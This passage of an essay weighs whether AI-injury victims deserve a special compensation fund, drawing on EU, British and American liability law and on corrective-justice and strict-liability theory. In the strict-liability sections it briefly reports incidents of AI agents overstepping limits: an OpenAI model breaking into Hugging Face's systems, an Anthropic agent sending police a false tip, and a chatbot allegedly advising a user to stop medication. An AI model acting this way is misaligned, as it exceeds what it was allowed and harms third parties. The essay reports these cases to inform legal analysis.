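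A restaurant chain can poison its customers and then go bankrupt for an unrelated reason, such as high rents, leaving them unpaid. AI may make this problem worse, because a small firm can reach many people. Character Technologies had about 70 employees in 2025, and its buyer is acquiring 21 million user accounts. A defect in such a product could injure more people than the firm could compensate. But the same is true of other software, and of a small company that makes one component for millions of cars.

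A fund that had already collected its levy could pay a victim whatever happened to the firm. Compulsory insurance could do the same while leaving the claim in tort law. Either would have to cover the harm in question, and a claims officer would find it much harder to decide whether a chatbot caused a suicide than whether a car hit Nora.

### What European, British and American law now covers

The European Union has gone furthest towards closing the gaps in proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect,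 or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

The directive also addresses some of the problems posed by learning systems and multiple contributors. Makers cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software or updates under their control. When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. But makers have a defence if science could not have revealed the defect at the time, so some victims of unforeseeable behaviour will still lose their claims unless their member state removes that defence. The directive also does not require makers to carry insurance.

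For claims based on fault, the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and allowed courts to presume a link between a defendant's carelessness and what the AI system did. This could have helped people whose harms product liability does not cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules there on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable and nobody calls it innovative. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

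The revised directive weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison, because it will soon apply product liability to AI software much as it does to chargers. Her demand that a new law cover testing and development is stronger. The debate followed incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during tests, before the agents were on the market, and product liability may not apply at that stage. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Even if she is right about preventing harm, the Act lets regulators fine companies but gives an injured person no right to damages.

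British law is generous to people hit by self-driving cars and much less so to other AI victims. Someone injured by a diagnostic program must normally prove negligence or rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed with physical goods in mind. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, consulted on this area of law. Parliament would have to enact any changes the Commission recommends.

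Most injury law in the United States is state law, but in October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, released a draft of a federal bill, the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when the developers' agents cause harm. This would help a family whose evidence was weak, but would do little for one whose defendant was already bankrupt.

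### Other victims with the same problems

A weaker version of the first premise is still true. Even under the EU's new rules, some AI victims will lose because of the scientific-knowledge defence, and others will win against firms that cannot pay. In future, some victims may also be unable to find a defendant because an anonymous person set an AI agent running and disappeared. The second premise is true of only some of these cases, since bankruptcy and anonymity are not peculiar to AI.

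The third premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose six factories on an industrial estate released the same chemical for thirty years, and people living nearby now have lung disease. Doctors can show that the chemical causes the disease, but not which factory's emissions made a particular resident ill. The owners may not have known of the danger at the time, and two of them have gone out of business. These residents face all four difficulties in the argument for an AI fund, even though no AI was involved. Da Silva makes a similar point about responsibility gaps, using the examples of a shipwreck and an oil spill in which many small failings add up to a disaster for which no person or group is fully responsible.

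A defender could reply that the residents should have a fund too, and that a legislature has to start somewhere. Governments can't be expected to solve every problem at once, but that is a reason to start with AI only if AI victims are more numerous, worse hurt or less likely to be compensated than other people whom tort law fails. The difficulties also have separate remedies: presumptions for opacity, strict liability for unforeseeable behaviour, joint liability for multiple contributors, and compulsory insurance for firms without money. Only people still unpaid after all of these would need a fund.

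Britain already has a fund of this residual kind for road accidents. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, whatever the driver did wrong. The EU's revised directive allows member states to compensate victims of any defective product who cannot recover because nobody is liable or the liable firm is insolvent. These states may use existing schemes or new ones, preferably without public money. A government could limit such a scheme to AI, but the same reason for compensation would apply to someone burned by a defective heater whose maker had gone out of business.

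Neither version would pay Carol, who was blinded by meningitis. If Nora has a valid claim against a bankrupt manufacturer, she has lost a right that Carol never had, the right to be paid by someone in particular. That distinguishes her from Carol regardless of how badly each is hurt. But Bill has lost the same right, and so have the residents near the factories if their claims are valid. The argument therefore supports a back-up fund for everyone who has a valid claim and nobody to collect from, which would cover more people than an AI scheme and fewer than general social insurance. If Nora has no valid claim because the car was faultless, she has lost no such right, and the argument does not distinguish her from Carol.

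## Corrective justice: whether a fund can pay what a wrongdoer owes

If Nora has a right to payment from a particular firm, that right comes from corrective justice. Under a special regime, a fund pays her instead of the firm. Philosophers disagree about whether the fund's payment repairs the wrong or only gives her the same amount of money.

Suppose, in a variation on Nora's case, that the developer of the car's software knew the system had trouble recognising pedestrians at dusk but skipped the last round of tests to meet a launch date. The car hits Nora at dusk, and her losses come to $1.6 million. The money could come from the developer, from a pool into which it and nine other developers pay equal levies, or from taxpayers. Nora is equally well off whoever pays, but the developer bears $1.6 million if it pays alone, $160,000 if the pool pays, and almost nothing if taxpayers do.

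The wrongdoer in this case is a company, and some people doubt that a company can be morally responsible for anything. Ewing (2015), in *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited*, argues that it can, using Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents. If that is wrong, corrective justice would have to apply to individual engineers and managers, few of whom could pay $1.6 million. Ewing also observes that a tort verdict determines both what the victim should receive and what the injurer should bear. A fund determines the two separately.

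### The debt between doer and sufferer

Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal theorist, holds that corrective justice links the doer and the sufferer of a single injustice. When the developer violates Nora's right, the wrong it does and the wrong she suffers are the same wrong, a relation he calls correlativity. Any reason for making the developer pay must therefore also be a reason for paying Nora. The developer's wealth and Nora's need both fail this test because each concerns only one of the two parties.

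Neither the nine careful developers nor the taxpayers wronged Nora, so on Weinrib's account their money does not settle what the careless developer owes her, even if it replaces everything she lost. An English court would similarly not reduce her damages if strangers raised $1.6 million for her, though this is partly because judges do not want to discourage generosity.

Weinrib accepts that a legislature may treat injuries as a matter of distributive justice, and that a society might be better off with a no-fault scheme. He denies only that such a scheme would provide corrective justice.

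The philosopher Arthur Ripstein explains why the loss belongs to the developer. He starts from the idea that no person is in charge of another, so each may use her own body and property for her own purposes. Someone who exposes others to unreasonable risk violates that independence if the risk turns into an injury. As Fornaroli (2024) explains in *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, Ripstein thinks the victim's right survives the violation. Nora had a right that the developer not carelessly destroy her sight. That right now entitles her to the nearest substitute the developer can provide, which is money, but it gives her no claim against developers who were careful.

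Liability insurance complicates both accounts. A careless driver or firm seldom pays damages directly. Their insurer does, using premiums from thousands of careful customers. If this still counts as the wrongdoer's payment, it is because the insurer is paying its customer's debt. A pool that the law required every developer to join could work the same way. If it paid Nora because one member had wronged her, the careful members would bear the cost as an insurer's other customers do.

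So a pool can satisfy Weinrib and Ripstein only after someone has established the debt by finding a wrong, a wrongdoer and a causal link. No-fault funds exist to avoid that inquiry. A claims officer who pays Nora after reading the car's log, without asking whether anyone skipped a test, has not paid anyone's debt. The fund could pay her at once and investigate afterwards, as in the recovery actions that Holm and colleagues propose for medical AI. If it then recovered the $1.6 million from the careless developer, the developer would bear the cost, as Weinrib and Ripstein think it should.

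### Coleman's two answers

The American philosopher Jules Coleman once held that corrective justice requires someone to annul wrongful losses but does not determine who, so any of the three payers could satisfy it. A state could not annul Nora's loss by robbing Carol, since that would create another wrongful loss, but it could use a fair levy or tax. The legal philosopher John Gardner points out in *Corrective Justice, Corrected* that, on this view, the choice between tort and a fund depends on their costs and benefits.

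In *The Practice of Corrective Justice* (1995), Coleman gives up his early view because it left the victim with a claim "in the air, against no one in particular". He argues that any plausible account has three elements: a human agent brought about the loss, the remedy is repair, and the claim holds between people who stand in some special relation. On his later view, people have a duty to repair the wrongful losses they are responsible for, so only the careless developer among Nora's three possible payers has that duty.

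Coleman nevertheless gives the law two ways to alter the duty. One is to settle what counts as performing it. He imagines a hurricane that leaves 100 people homeless in a community where 1,000 people have a duty to help. Shelter will cost $300,000, so the local government sets up a project and requires each of the 1,000 to contribute $300. Someone who gives $300 to one homeless person instead has not discharged the duty. Coleman suggests that the law can shape duties of repair in the same way.

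The comparison fits a pool of developers poorly because the ten developers have no common duty to Nora, whereas the 1,000 people all have the same duty and their contributions exactly cover it. A law that lets the careless developer discharge a $1.6 million debt by paying $160,000 cancels most of that debt and makes nine firms that owed her nothing pay the rest. The comparison works better if each developer's levy buys cover for its own future wrongs, as an insurance premium does.

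The law can also cancel the duty of repair. Coleman gives the example of New Zealand, assuming for simplicity that general taxation covers all accident costs there. Someone who wrongfully injures another person may still have a duty to apologise, but has no duty to compensate them for the loss. Coleman thinks that a community's lack of this duty is not a moral failure in itself, but that it may weaken members' sense of personal responsibility, and that people can criticise the community for that.

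This argument supports general social insurance much more than it supports an AI fund. In the New Zealand that Coleman describes, neither careless developers nor careless drivers have to pay for the losses they cause. If a country cancelled that duty only for AI developers, the driver who blinded Amy would still have to pay her. The developers would need to justify being exempt from a duty that everyone else still had. The fund would not justify the exemption, because a fund could pay the driver's victims too.

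### Gardner's surviving reasons

Coleman's later view leaves open why wrongdoers should repair losses at all. Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, argues that they should do so for largely the same reasons that supported the duty they broke. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, in which a father promises to take his children to the beach today but has to spend the day rescuing a student from serious trouble. The father can no longer keep his promise, but he should take the children tomorrow if he can, for largely the same reasons. Similarly, a bus passenger who travels further than she paid for can no longer pay in advance, but she should send the rest of the fare because the company still needs money to run its buses.

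Gardner calls this the continuity thesis. Breaking a duty can end it, but the reasons for the duty often remain, and they are then reasons to do the next best thing. The developer had a duty not to injure pedestrians through carelessness, partly because injuries make people's lives worse. It cannot undo Nora's injury, but it can limit how much worse her life becomes by paying for her care and lost earnings, and whatever it cannot put right remains a reason for regret.

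On Gardner's account, another party can perform this duty for the wrongdoer. An insurer can do it, and so can a bank that a court orders to pay the victim from the wrongdoer's account. A pool could therefore repair the developer's wrong by paying on the developer's behalf. Gardner leaves aside the difficult question of what acting on someone's behalf involves, but a payment Nora would have received even if nobody had wronged her seems not to qualify. Ordinary disability benefits are an example, since the state would have paid her the same amount if meningitis had blinded her.

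Gardner also thinks that tort law must be judged by its results. If its purpose is to get wrongdoers to repair their wrongs, it has to be good at that, or corrective justice itself becomes a reason to abolish it. To use invented figures, suppose careless AI developers injure 100 people a year and only 30 victims collect damages, because the others lack money or evidence. If a fund pays all 100 and later recovers the full cost from the responsible developer in 60 cases, it gets wrongdoers to repair twice as many injuries as the courts did.

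This advantage over tort depends on the recovery actions. A fund that paid all 100 victims generously but never pursued a careless developer would do less corrective justice than the courts, even if it left the victims much better off. The advantage also isn't specific to AI. If victims of careless surgeons had the same trouble collecting, a fund with the same recovery rate would be an equal improvement for them.

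### Civil recourse

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American tort scholars, emphasise the victim's choice whether to sue. A court will order the developer that blinded Nora to pay only if she sues, and she may decide not to. On their civil recourse theory, tort law gives victims a legal power to hold wrongdoers to account. Because the state forbids Nora to take revenge, they argue, it should give her a lawful way to act against the firm that wronged her.

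Who controls the claim therefore matters more than who supplies the money. A fund that abolished lawsuits would take that control from Nora even if it paid her in full and recovered every dollar from the developer. Under Pearl's fund, as in an ordinary settlement, only victims who accept an award would waive their right to sue, so Nora could keep control of her claim by refusing the money. But if she cannot wait for a trial, she may feel that she has to accept. A fund could ease that pressure by paying for her care immediately and letting her sue for the rest.

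Civil recourse theory is less helpful to a victim whose defendant is bankrupt. Nora could sue the developer and win, and so hold it to account, but collect nothing. The theory explains why she should be able to sue, but a fund to make up the shortfall needs a separate justification.

All these accounts allow a careless developer to pay, but they disagree about who else may pay. They largely agree about accidents in which nobody was careless.

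| Account | A pool of developers | Taxpayers | If nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinrib and Ripstein | Only if it pays the careless developer's debt | No, unless the state recovers the money | The developer owes nothing |
| Coleman's early view | Yes | Yes | There is no wrongful loss to annul |
| Coleman's later view | Yes, if the law validly makes this a way to repair | They may replace the duty of repair | There is no duty of repair |
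| Gardner | Yes, when it acts for the careless developer | Only if they act for the developer | Nothing, unless the duty was not to injure at all |
| Civil recourse | Yes, if the victim can still choose to sue | Yes, on the same condition | The victim has no wrong to pursue |

### When nobody was careless

Suppose instead that the developer ran every sensible test and the car still hit Nora. Coleman describes someone who knocks a stranger down in a crowded street through no fault of his own. Common decency may require him to help the stranger up and wait for an ambulance, but corrective justice does not require him to pay for the stranger's losses. By the same reasoning, the careful developer might owe Nora some immediate help, but not forty years of lost earnings.

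Gardner's account allows a different answer, because he thinks people can breach some duties without being at fault. The father was right to rescue the student, yet he still owes his children a trip to the beach. If developers have a duty not to injure pedestrians, and not merely a duty to take care, then even a careful developer whose software injures one has breached it and should repair the loss. But that duty would be hard to confine to software, because a careful human driver who hits a pedestrian would seem to have breached it too.

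Adam Slavny recognises three grounds for a duty to compensate besides wrongdoing, none of which depends on carelessness, according to *Making Up for What?*, Fornaroli's review of his book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023). Some conduct is permissible only if the person compensates anyone it harms. People who harm others blamelessly still have reason to reduce the harm. And distributive fairness sometimes requires payment from whoever benefited from the risk or could have avoided it most cheaply.

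The condition could apply to self-driving cars. A city might reasonably let them onto its streets only if their operators compensate anyone the cars hit. Operators would then do nothing wrong by running the cars, but would wrong Nora by refusing to pay. A pool could meet this condition, since what matters is that she is compensated. But the same condition could apply to a quarry that uses explosives or a company that transports toxic chemicals.

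The type of harm also affects how far a promise of compensation can justify a risk. Slavny distinguishes negating a harm, which leaves the victim's future exactly as it would have been, from counterbalancing it, which makes up for the loss with other benefits. A prompt refund more or less negates the harm when a chatbot charges a customer twice, but no payment can negate blindness. A promise of compensation therefore does least to justify risks of severe injury, even though victims need a fund most for those injuries.

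Slavny's argument about blameless harm draws on the ethics of self-defence. Suppose a gust of wind blows a man off a ledge towards a woman below. Many philosophers think he should bear a greater burden to avoid crushing her than a bystander would have to bear to save her. Slavny infers that if the man cannot avoid crushing her, he should bear a similar burden afterwards by compensating her. On this reasoning, if a careful developer should have been willing to spend $500,000 to stop its car from hitting Nora, it may owe her up to that much if the car hits her.

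Fornaroli replies that the falling man is as innocent as a bystander and is usually just the person best placed to reduce the harm. If a bystander could prevent twice as much harm by bearing a slightly greater burden, the bystander may be the one who should act. After a crash, an insurer or a government health service is often better placed than a software company to help a blind woman. If Fornaroli is right, the fact that a blameless company's product caused the injury does not by itself show that the company should pay.

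### The chance to take responsibility

The philosopher David Enoch worries that public insurance deprives injurers of one way to take responsibility. He builds on Williams's example of the blameless lorry driver. In Enoch's view, the driver is not already responsible for the child's death but has the power to take responsibility for it, much as people can take on obligations by making promises. Sometimes he has a duty to do so. Paying compensation is one way to take responsibility. Where the state pays instead, as in New Zealand, the driver loses that opportunity, although Enoch thinks the state could make up for it by giving injurers a formal way to apologise.

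One critic replied in 2020 that the driver does not need the law's help, because he can apologise to the family in person and look out for them in later years. A formal procedure could also make an exceptional gesture expected, so that people would think badly of the next driver who did not use it. The critic's deeper objection is that good institutions can change what people should feel responsible for. Airbags and automatic brakes mean that drivers need less skill to travel safely, and few people would remove automatic brakes to preserve that skill. Likewise, where everyone has accident cover, paying a victim personally may become something admirable that nobody should expect.

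The reply is convincing about money but less so about explanations. A government can replace Nora's earnings, but only the developer can tell her why it skipped the tests. Tort law often doesn't get her that explanation either, because insurers handle many claims and defendants commonly settle without admitting liability. Fornaroli reports Slavny's view that an admission of liability or an apology can provide much of the value people see in wrongdoers paying their own victims. A fund could require its members to meet the people they injure and explain what happened. A general accident scheme could require the same, so Enoch's argument does not favour a scheme reserved for AI.

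### Whether correction has to mean compensation

Suppose two developers skip the same test for the same reason. One developer's car blinds Nora, and the other's scratches a parked van. Both firms showed the same disregard for other people, but one owes $1.6 million and the other perhaps $500. In *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, Fornaroli uses this kind of mismatch to argue against Ripstein. If the wrong lies in disrespect for another person's independence, it is hard to see why the size of the damage should determine the remedy.

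Fornaroli also doubts Gardner's continuity thesis, because a breach can create a new reason. Someone who carelessly breaks a friend's porcelain dog should apologise because she failed to take care, and that failure was not among her original reasons for taking care. Gardner could answer that he offers the thesis only as an explanation of repair. He thinks that apologies express regret and guilt, which a court cannot feel on a wrongdoer's behalf.

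In Fornaroli's own view, people wrong others by failing to give them the concern they deserve as moral equals, and they correct the wrong by showing that they now take those people seriously. An apology is the standard way to do this. A firm that cut corners to save money may also have to give up what it saved. If the developer saved $200,000 by skipping the tests, it might owe Nora that sum and an apology. Distributive justice would determine who should bear the other $1.4 million of her losses. The developer's conduct could still count, but so could other considerations, such as who can best afford to pay.

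Slavny makes almost the opposite distinction. He treats compensation as the main aim of corrective duties, and apologies as a further response to wrongdoing. In his view, a wrongdoer has shown too little regard for some value, such as other people's safety, and must now show it more regard than would have been enough before. Fornaroli finds this hard to reconcile with Slavny's claim that the size of the harm also affects what the wrongdoer owes, since a few seconds' distraction can cause enormous damage.

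Their disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because Slavny does not think corrective duties require the present tort system. He compares it with a no-fault fund and with a pool financed by everyone who imposes wrongful risks, whether or not they injure anyone. Ewing mentions a similar "at-fault pool". Under such a pool, if four of the ten developers had skipped the dusk tests, each would pay $400,000 towards Nora's award, and the six careful firms would pay nothing. Inspectors would have to find carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone, which may be easier with ten developers than with millions of drivers. Slavny concludes that the usual moral arguments for tort are flawed or limited, but he does not call for abolishing it completely.

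Fornaroli probably separates respect from compensation too sharply. Fornaroli accepts that a thief can show respect for the owner only by returning what he stole. If respect can require returning a stolen laptop, it is not obvious why it could never require paying for a laptop that someone crushed by driving carelessly. The owner has lost the same thing, and in each case someone gave her interests too little weight. But the objection to scaling the whole debt to the damage is still strong, especially when a small lapse causes a loss that no ordinary person could repay.

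If Fornaroli is right, corrective justice allows a fund to pay all of Nora's losses, as long as the developer makes amends in some other way. But this makes a special regime harder to justify over general social insurance. Once the question is who should bear the cost of blindness, Carol can ask it too, and the developer's apology to Nora does not settle who should bear Carol's costs.

### Wrongs and AI as categories

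If Fornaroli is mistaken and wrongdoers do owe compensation, Nora has a claim that Carol lacks, because a careless developer wronged Nora, while Carol lost her sight without anyone wronging her. But many people with no connection to AI have the same kind of claim as Nora, including Bill, who was wronged by a careless driver. Now suppose Omar is blinded by a self-driving car whose developer took every reasonable precaution. No one wronged him, so he has no such claim. A no-fault AI fund would still pay him, along with Nora, but would not pay Bill or Carol.

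A defender could say that the fund uses AI's involvement only as a rough proxy for wrongdoing. If carelessness caused nearly all AI injuries, paying a few people like Omar might be cheaper than investigating every case. But no proposal for an AI fund shows that the proportion is that high, and it could fall as developers learn to prevent the accidents that care can prevent. Even if every AI injury resulted from wrongdoing, that would not justify excluding Bill, because a fund that exists to pay wrongdoers' debts has the same reason to pay him as to pay Nora.

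## Fairness between those who profit from AI risks and those who bear them

Nobody wronged Omar, but he can still complain that the self-driving car's operator collects fares and its passengers get convenient rides, while he is left without his sight. Some tort theorists think that people who gain from a risk should bear the cost of the injuries it causes, whether or not they were careless. This is an argument from distributive justice, but it applies only within a single activity, such as running robotaxis. It compares the people who gain from the activity with the people it injures, and ignores how well off either group is in other ways.

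### One-sided risks

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that a victim has a right to compensation when the injury results from a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from any risk the victim imposed in return. If a plane crashes into a house, the homeowner can recover even if the pilot flew perfectly, because houses do not endanger planes. If two planes collide, each exposed the other to about the same danger, so neither side owes the other anything unless it was careless.

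In an English case decided in 1868, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay, although only his contractors had been careless. Fletcher thinks the mill owner would have won in textile country, where many landowners kept reservoirs and each exposed the others to the risk of flooding. The underlying principle is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must put up with the ordinary risks they all impose on each other, such as those of keeping dogs, but they can claim compensation when someone exposes them to greater risk.

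On this view, an activity's usefulness doesn't remove the duty to compensate its victims. A streetcar company might show that safer rails would raise fares by more than the occasional accident costs. Fletcher asks why its passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims. Similarly, a robotaxi company could not refuse to pay Omar on the ground that its cars save lives overall.

Fletcher excuses some people who create one-sided risks, including those who could not have known about them. An irrigation company in Utah frightened the mink on a nearby farm with its blasting, and the mothers killed 230 of their young. The court dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody would have anticipated this. An AI company might have the same excuse if its system did something bizarre, though not if its self-driving car hit a pedestrian. An excuse leaves the victim with a right to compensation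 but nobody to claim it from. Fletcher suggests that victims of one-sided risks "might have a claim of priority in a social insurance scheme", but does not develop the idea.

The test also requires someone to decide which risks are of the same kind. The risk from one neighbour's dog presumably offsets the risk from another's cat, but it is less clear whether a cyclist and a motorist expose each other to the same kind of risk. Fletcher admits that this is a matter of judgement. Slavny (2024) makes a deeper objection in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, arguing that there is no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity as such. Slavny thinks it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Suppose a village hires a firm to blast away a loose cliff above its houses, and a stone breaks a villager's arm. The firm imposed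 a risk on the villager, who imposed none in return, but it did so for the village's benefit, so it seems fairer for the whole village to share the cost.

### Enterprise liability and luck

Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, gives more weight to benefits. People need security from injury, but also the freedom to do things that put others at some risk. If an activity benefits and endangers everyone equally, it is fair to start by sharing its burdens equally. People who benefit more should bear more of the cost of accidents. Enterprise liability puts this into practice by charging the cost of accidents to the activity that produced them and spreading it among the people who take part.

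Strict liability spreads the cost of accidents only when an activity is large enough for its accidents to be predictable. In an American case from 1850, a man trying to separate two fighting dogs with a stick hit a bystander in the eye. Strict liability would merely have moved a heavy loss from one unlucky person to another. But a company that fills enough bottles with fizzy drink can estimate how many will burst and include the cost of the injuries in its price. Similarly, if a robotaxi operator sold ten million rides a year and caused $20 million of unavoidable injuries, strict liability would add $2 to each fare. Under fault liability, passengers would not pay that $2, and a few victims would bear the whole $20 million.

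Keating thinks this is fair to the operator too, because the operator chose to take the risk for its own advantage, and people who expect the profits of a venture normally accept its losses. The law also lets the operator endanger strangers without asking them, and it is reasonable to make the operator pay for their injuries in return.

Keating also claims that strict liability reduces the role of moral luck, which is the effect of things people do not control on their responsibility. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, two drivers, Fate and Fortune, both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on safely. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. Only Fate is ruined, although both drivers were equally careless. If everyone who created similar risks paid into a common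 pool, Fate and Fortune would bear similar costs, and the motorcyclist would be more likely to receive his money. Fate might still feel worse than Fortune about what he had done.

For AI companies, this is a weaker reason for strict liability than the argument from benefits. As Keating accepts, liability insurance already spreads the cost of carelessness, so enterprise liability would only add the spreading of costs from accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. A company with 10,000 cars also depends less on luck than a single driver does, because if its software fails once in every million trips, it will soon have a crash. A start-up with twenty cars might go years without a crash or be bankrupted by one in its first month, but insurance could protect it as well as a special fund could.

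### Matching, spreading and equality

The argument that companies should pay because they benefit is different from two common defenses of enterprise liability, that companies can afford to pay and that they can pass the cost on to many customers. *Egalitarianism as Justification* (Keren-Paz, 2003) distinguishes three aims: matching burdens to benefits, spreading losses so that nobody suffers a sudden large one, and reducing inequality.

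Suppose a charity runs self-driving minibuses for people on low incomes. One of the minibuses breaks a wealthy surgeon's wrist through nobody's fault, and she loses $300,000 in earnings. If those who benefit from the service had to bear its burdens, the passengers would pay an extra 25 cents per ride, based on 1.2 million rides a year. If the only aim were to spread the loss, the surgeon's own insurer could pay, at a cost of 50 cents to each of its 600,000 customers. Someone who cared only about equality might leave much of the loss with the surgeon, because the passengers are poorer.

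Keren-Paz gives an example that makes the surgeon's side look weaker still. George earns $1,000 a month and heats his house with cheap coal, partly for the sake of his sick daughter. His neighbour Elaine, who earns $18,000 a month, loses $900 because of the smoke. Cleaner coal would cost George another $600. He would count as careless under the usual cost-benefit test for negligence, because he could prevent a $900 loss for $600. But he would give up 60 per cent of his income to save Elaine 5 per cent of hers, and Keren-Paz thinks his decision to keep burning cheap coal is reasonable.

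If Elaine burns cheap coal, and her smoke costs George $600 while cleaner coal would cost her another $900, she is not negligent under the usual test. Keren-Paz would call her negligent, though he concedes that fewer people will share this intuition. Matching and equality both count against her, since she gains from the coal and can more easily bear the cost. They conflict when George burns the coal, because he gains from it but can less easily bear the cost. Keren-Paz sees the appeal of making people pay for the activities they benefit from, but points out that societies often accept subsidies. For instance, passengers on busy bus routes help pay for quieter ones.

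Of the three aims, only matching depends on who ran the risk. Spreading losses and equality also seem to support making AI companies pay, because the companies are usually richer than the people they injure and can spread a loss among many customers. But taxpayers are a larger pool than any company's customers, so they could spread the loss more thinly. Equality depends on how much people have, and Carol, blinded by meningitis, may have less than Omar.

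### A pedestrian, a subscriber and a hacked company

The argument is strongest for a pedestrian like Omar who is hit by a robotaxi. He poses almost no danger to the car, and Fletcher regards driving in general as a one-sided risk to pedestrians. The argument is nearly as strong if Omar sometimes takes robotaxis himself. If he took ten rides a year, his proportionate share of the operator's accident costs would be $20, but he might lose $1.6 million if he were hit and not compensated.

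Collisions between vehicles are less clear. Two robotaxis expose each other to about the same risk, so Fletcher would require proof of carelessness, while Keating would still charge the cost of the accident to the activity. If robotaxis become much safer than human drivers, the human drivers will impose the greater risk. A robotaxi passenger hurt in a collision with a careful human driver could then have a claim against that driver on Fletcher's test, while the driver might have none against the robotaxi company.

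A paying chatbot user who is harmed by the service also benefits from it. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result, according to The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). Suppose a subscriber to another chatbot is badly injured in a similar way. She gained something from her subscription, but so did all the subscribers who were not hurt. If the service has ten million subscribers and causes $12 million of such losses a year, spreading the cost among them would add 10 cents to each monthly bill.

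The company might reply that she could have checked the advice, which is relevant if avoidability matters as much as Slavny thinks. A German court rejected a similar defence in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Keating uses a similar test, assigning accidents to an enterprise when the harm is one of its characteristic risks. Bad medical advice may well be a characteristic risk of a chatbot that answers medical questions, but tripping on the stairs while reading its answers is not.

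A company whose systems are breached by another firm's AI agent may or may not have been a participant in the risk. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, July 2026) discusses an OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of several other services. OpenAI had tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Hugging Face benefits from the AI industry in general but had no particular stake in this test. A hospital breached in the same way would have even less connection to the test.

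If two AI companies both test agents that might break into each other's systems, they put each other at similar risk, like two planes in the same airspace. Under Fletcher's test, neither could recover without showing that the other was careless. Their losses may also differ from Omar's. Keating's argument concerns physical injury, which can prevent people from pursuing almost any plan they have, while the data reported stolen in the OpenAI incident consisted of answers to a test of hacking ability. A company can have a good claim for the cost of repairing its systems without needing compensation as urgently as a person who has lost his sight.

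### The return of strict liability in 2026

In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compared developing the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argued that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, an AI company that follows standard safety practices may escape liability even if it should not have released the system at all.

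Strict liability for AI companies was gaining a lot of support by October 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Recent incidents included an Anthropic agent trying to fill in visa applications and sending police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted AI makers and users to face civil and criminal liability. Some supporters on the technolibertarian right see liability as an alternative to regulation. Marcus (2026) supports liability but says in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* that it is no argument against regulating AI.

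American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but usually only when those activities are uncommon. Deven Desai, writing in The Conversation, thinks lawyers could meet this condition for rogue systems that most people cannot use. Fletcher's test helps explain the condition, since common activities tend to create risks that people impose on one another. But an activity can be common without its risks being mutual. Millions of people may use a chatbot, while only the company that runs it exposes others to its bad advice. Another obstacle, Porcaro notes, is that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm but not stolen data or purely financial loss.

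Critics worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that if an AI system's benefits greatly exceed its risks, its developer can pay for the harm, raise prices and continue at much the same pace. In Weil's view, liability would slow development only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when developers should be cautious. This argument is strong when customers pay roughly what a service is worth to them, but weaker when much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing.

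This is a particular problem for open-source development, which Kahn says strict liability could curtail. Suppose a small group gives away a model that is worth $50 million a year to its users but causes $5 million of harm. Strict liability could make the group withdraw the model, even though the benefits are ten times the harm. The principle that those who benefit should pay would instead put most of the cost on the businesses that profit from the model. Those businesses might be difficult to find, since anyone can copy an open model, and some of the people who use it to cause harm will be criminals with no money.

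Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work and could push AI companies into their customers' markets, perhaps because a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather run the business itself. Weil accepts that some companies might move abroad and that no developer could pay for a large enough disaster. He therefore proposes punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one.

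Suppose an AI system causes a patient $200,000 of harm in a way that shows it had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A court might add $10 million to the award for that risk. It may be sensible to charge the developer this amount, but it is hard to see why the patient should receive all of it when millions of other people faced the same danger.

### Who should pay and who should be paid

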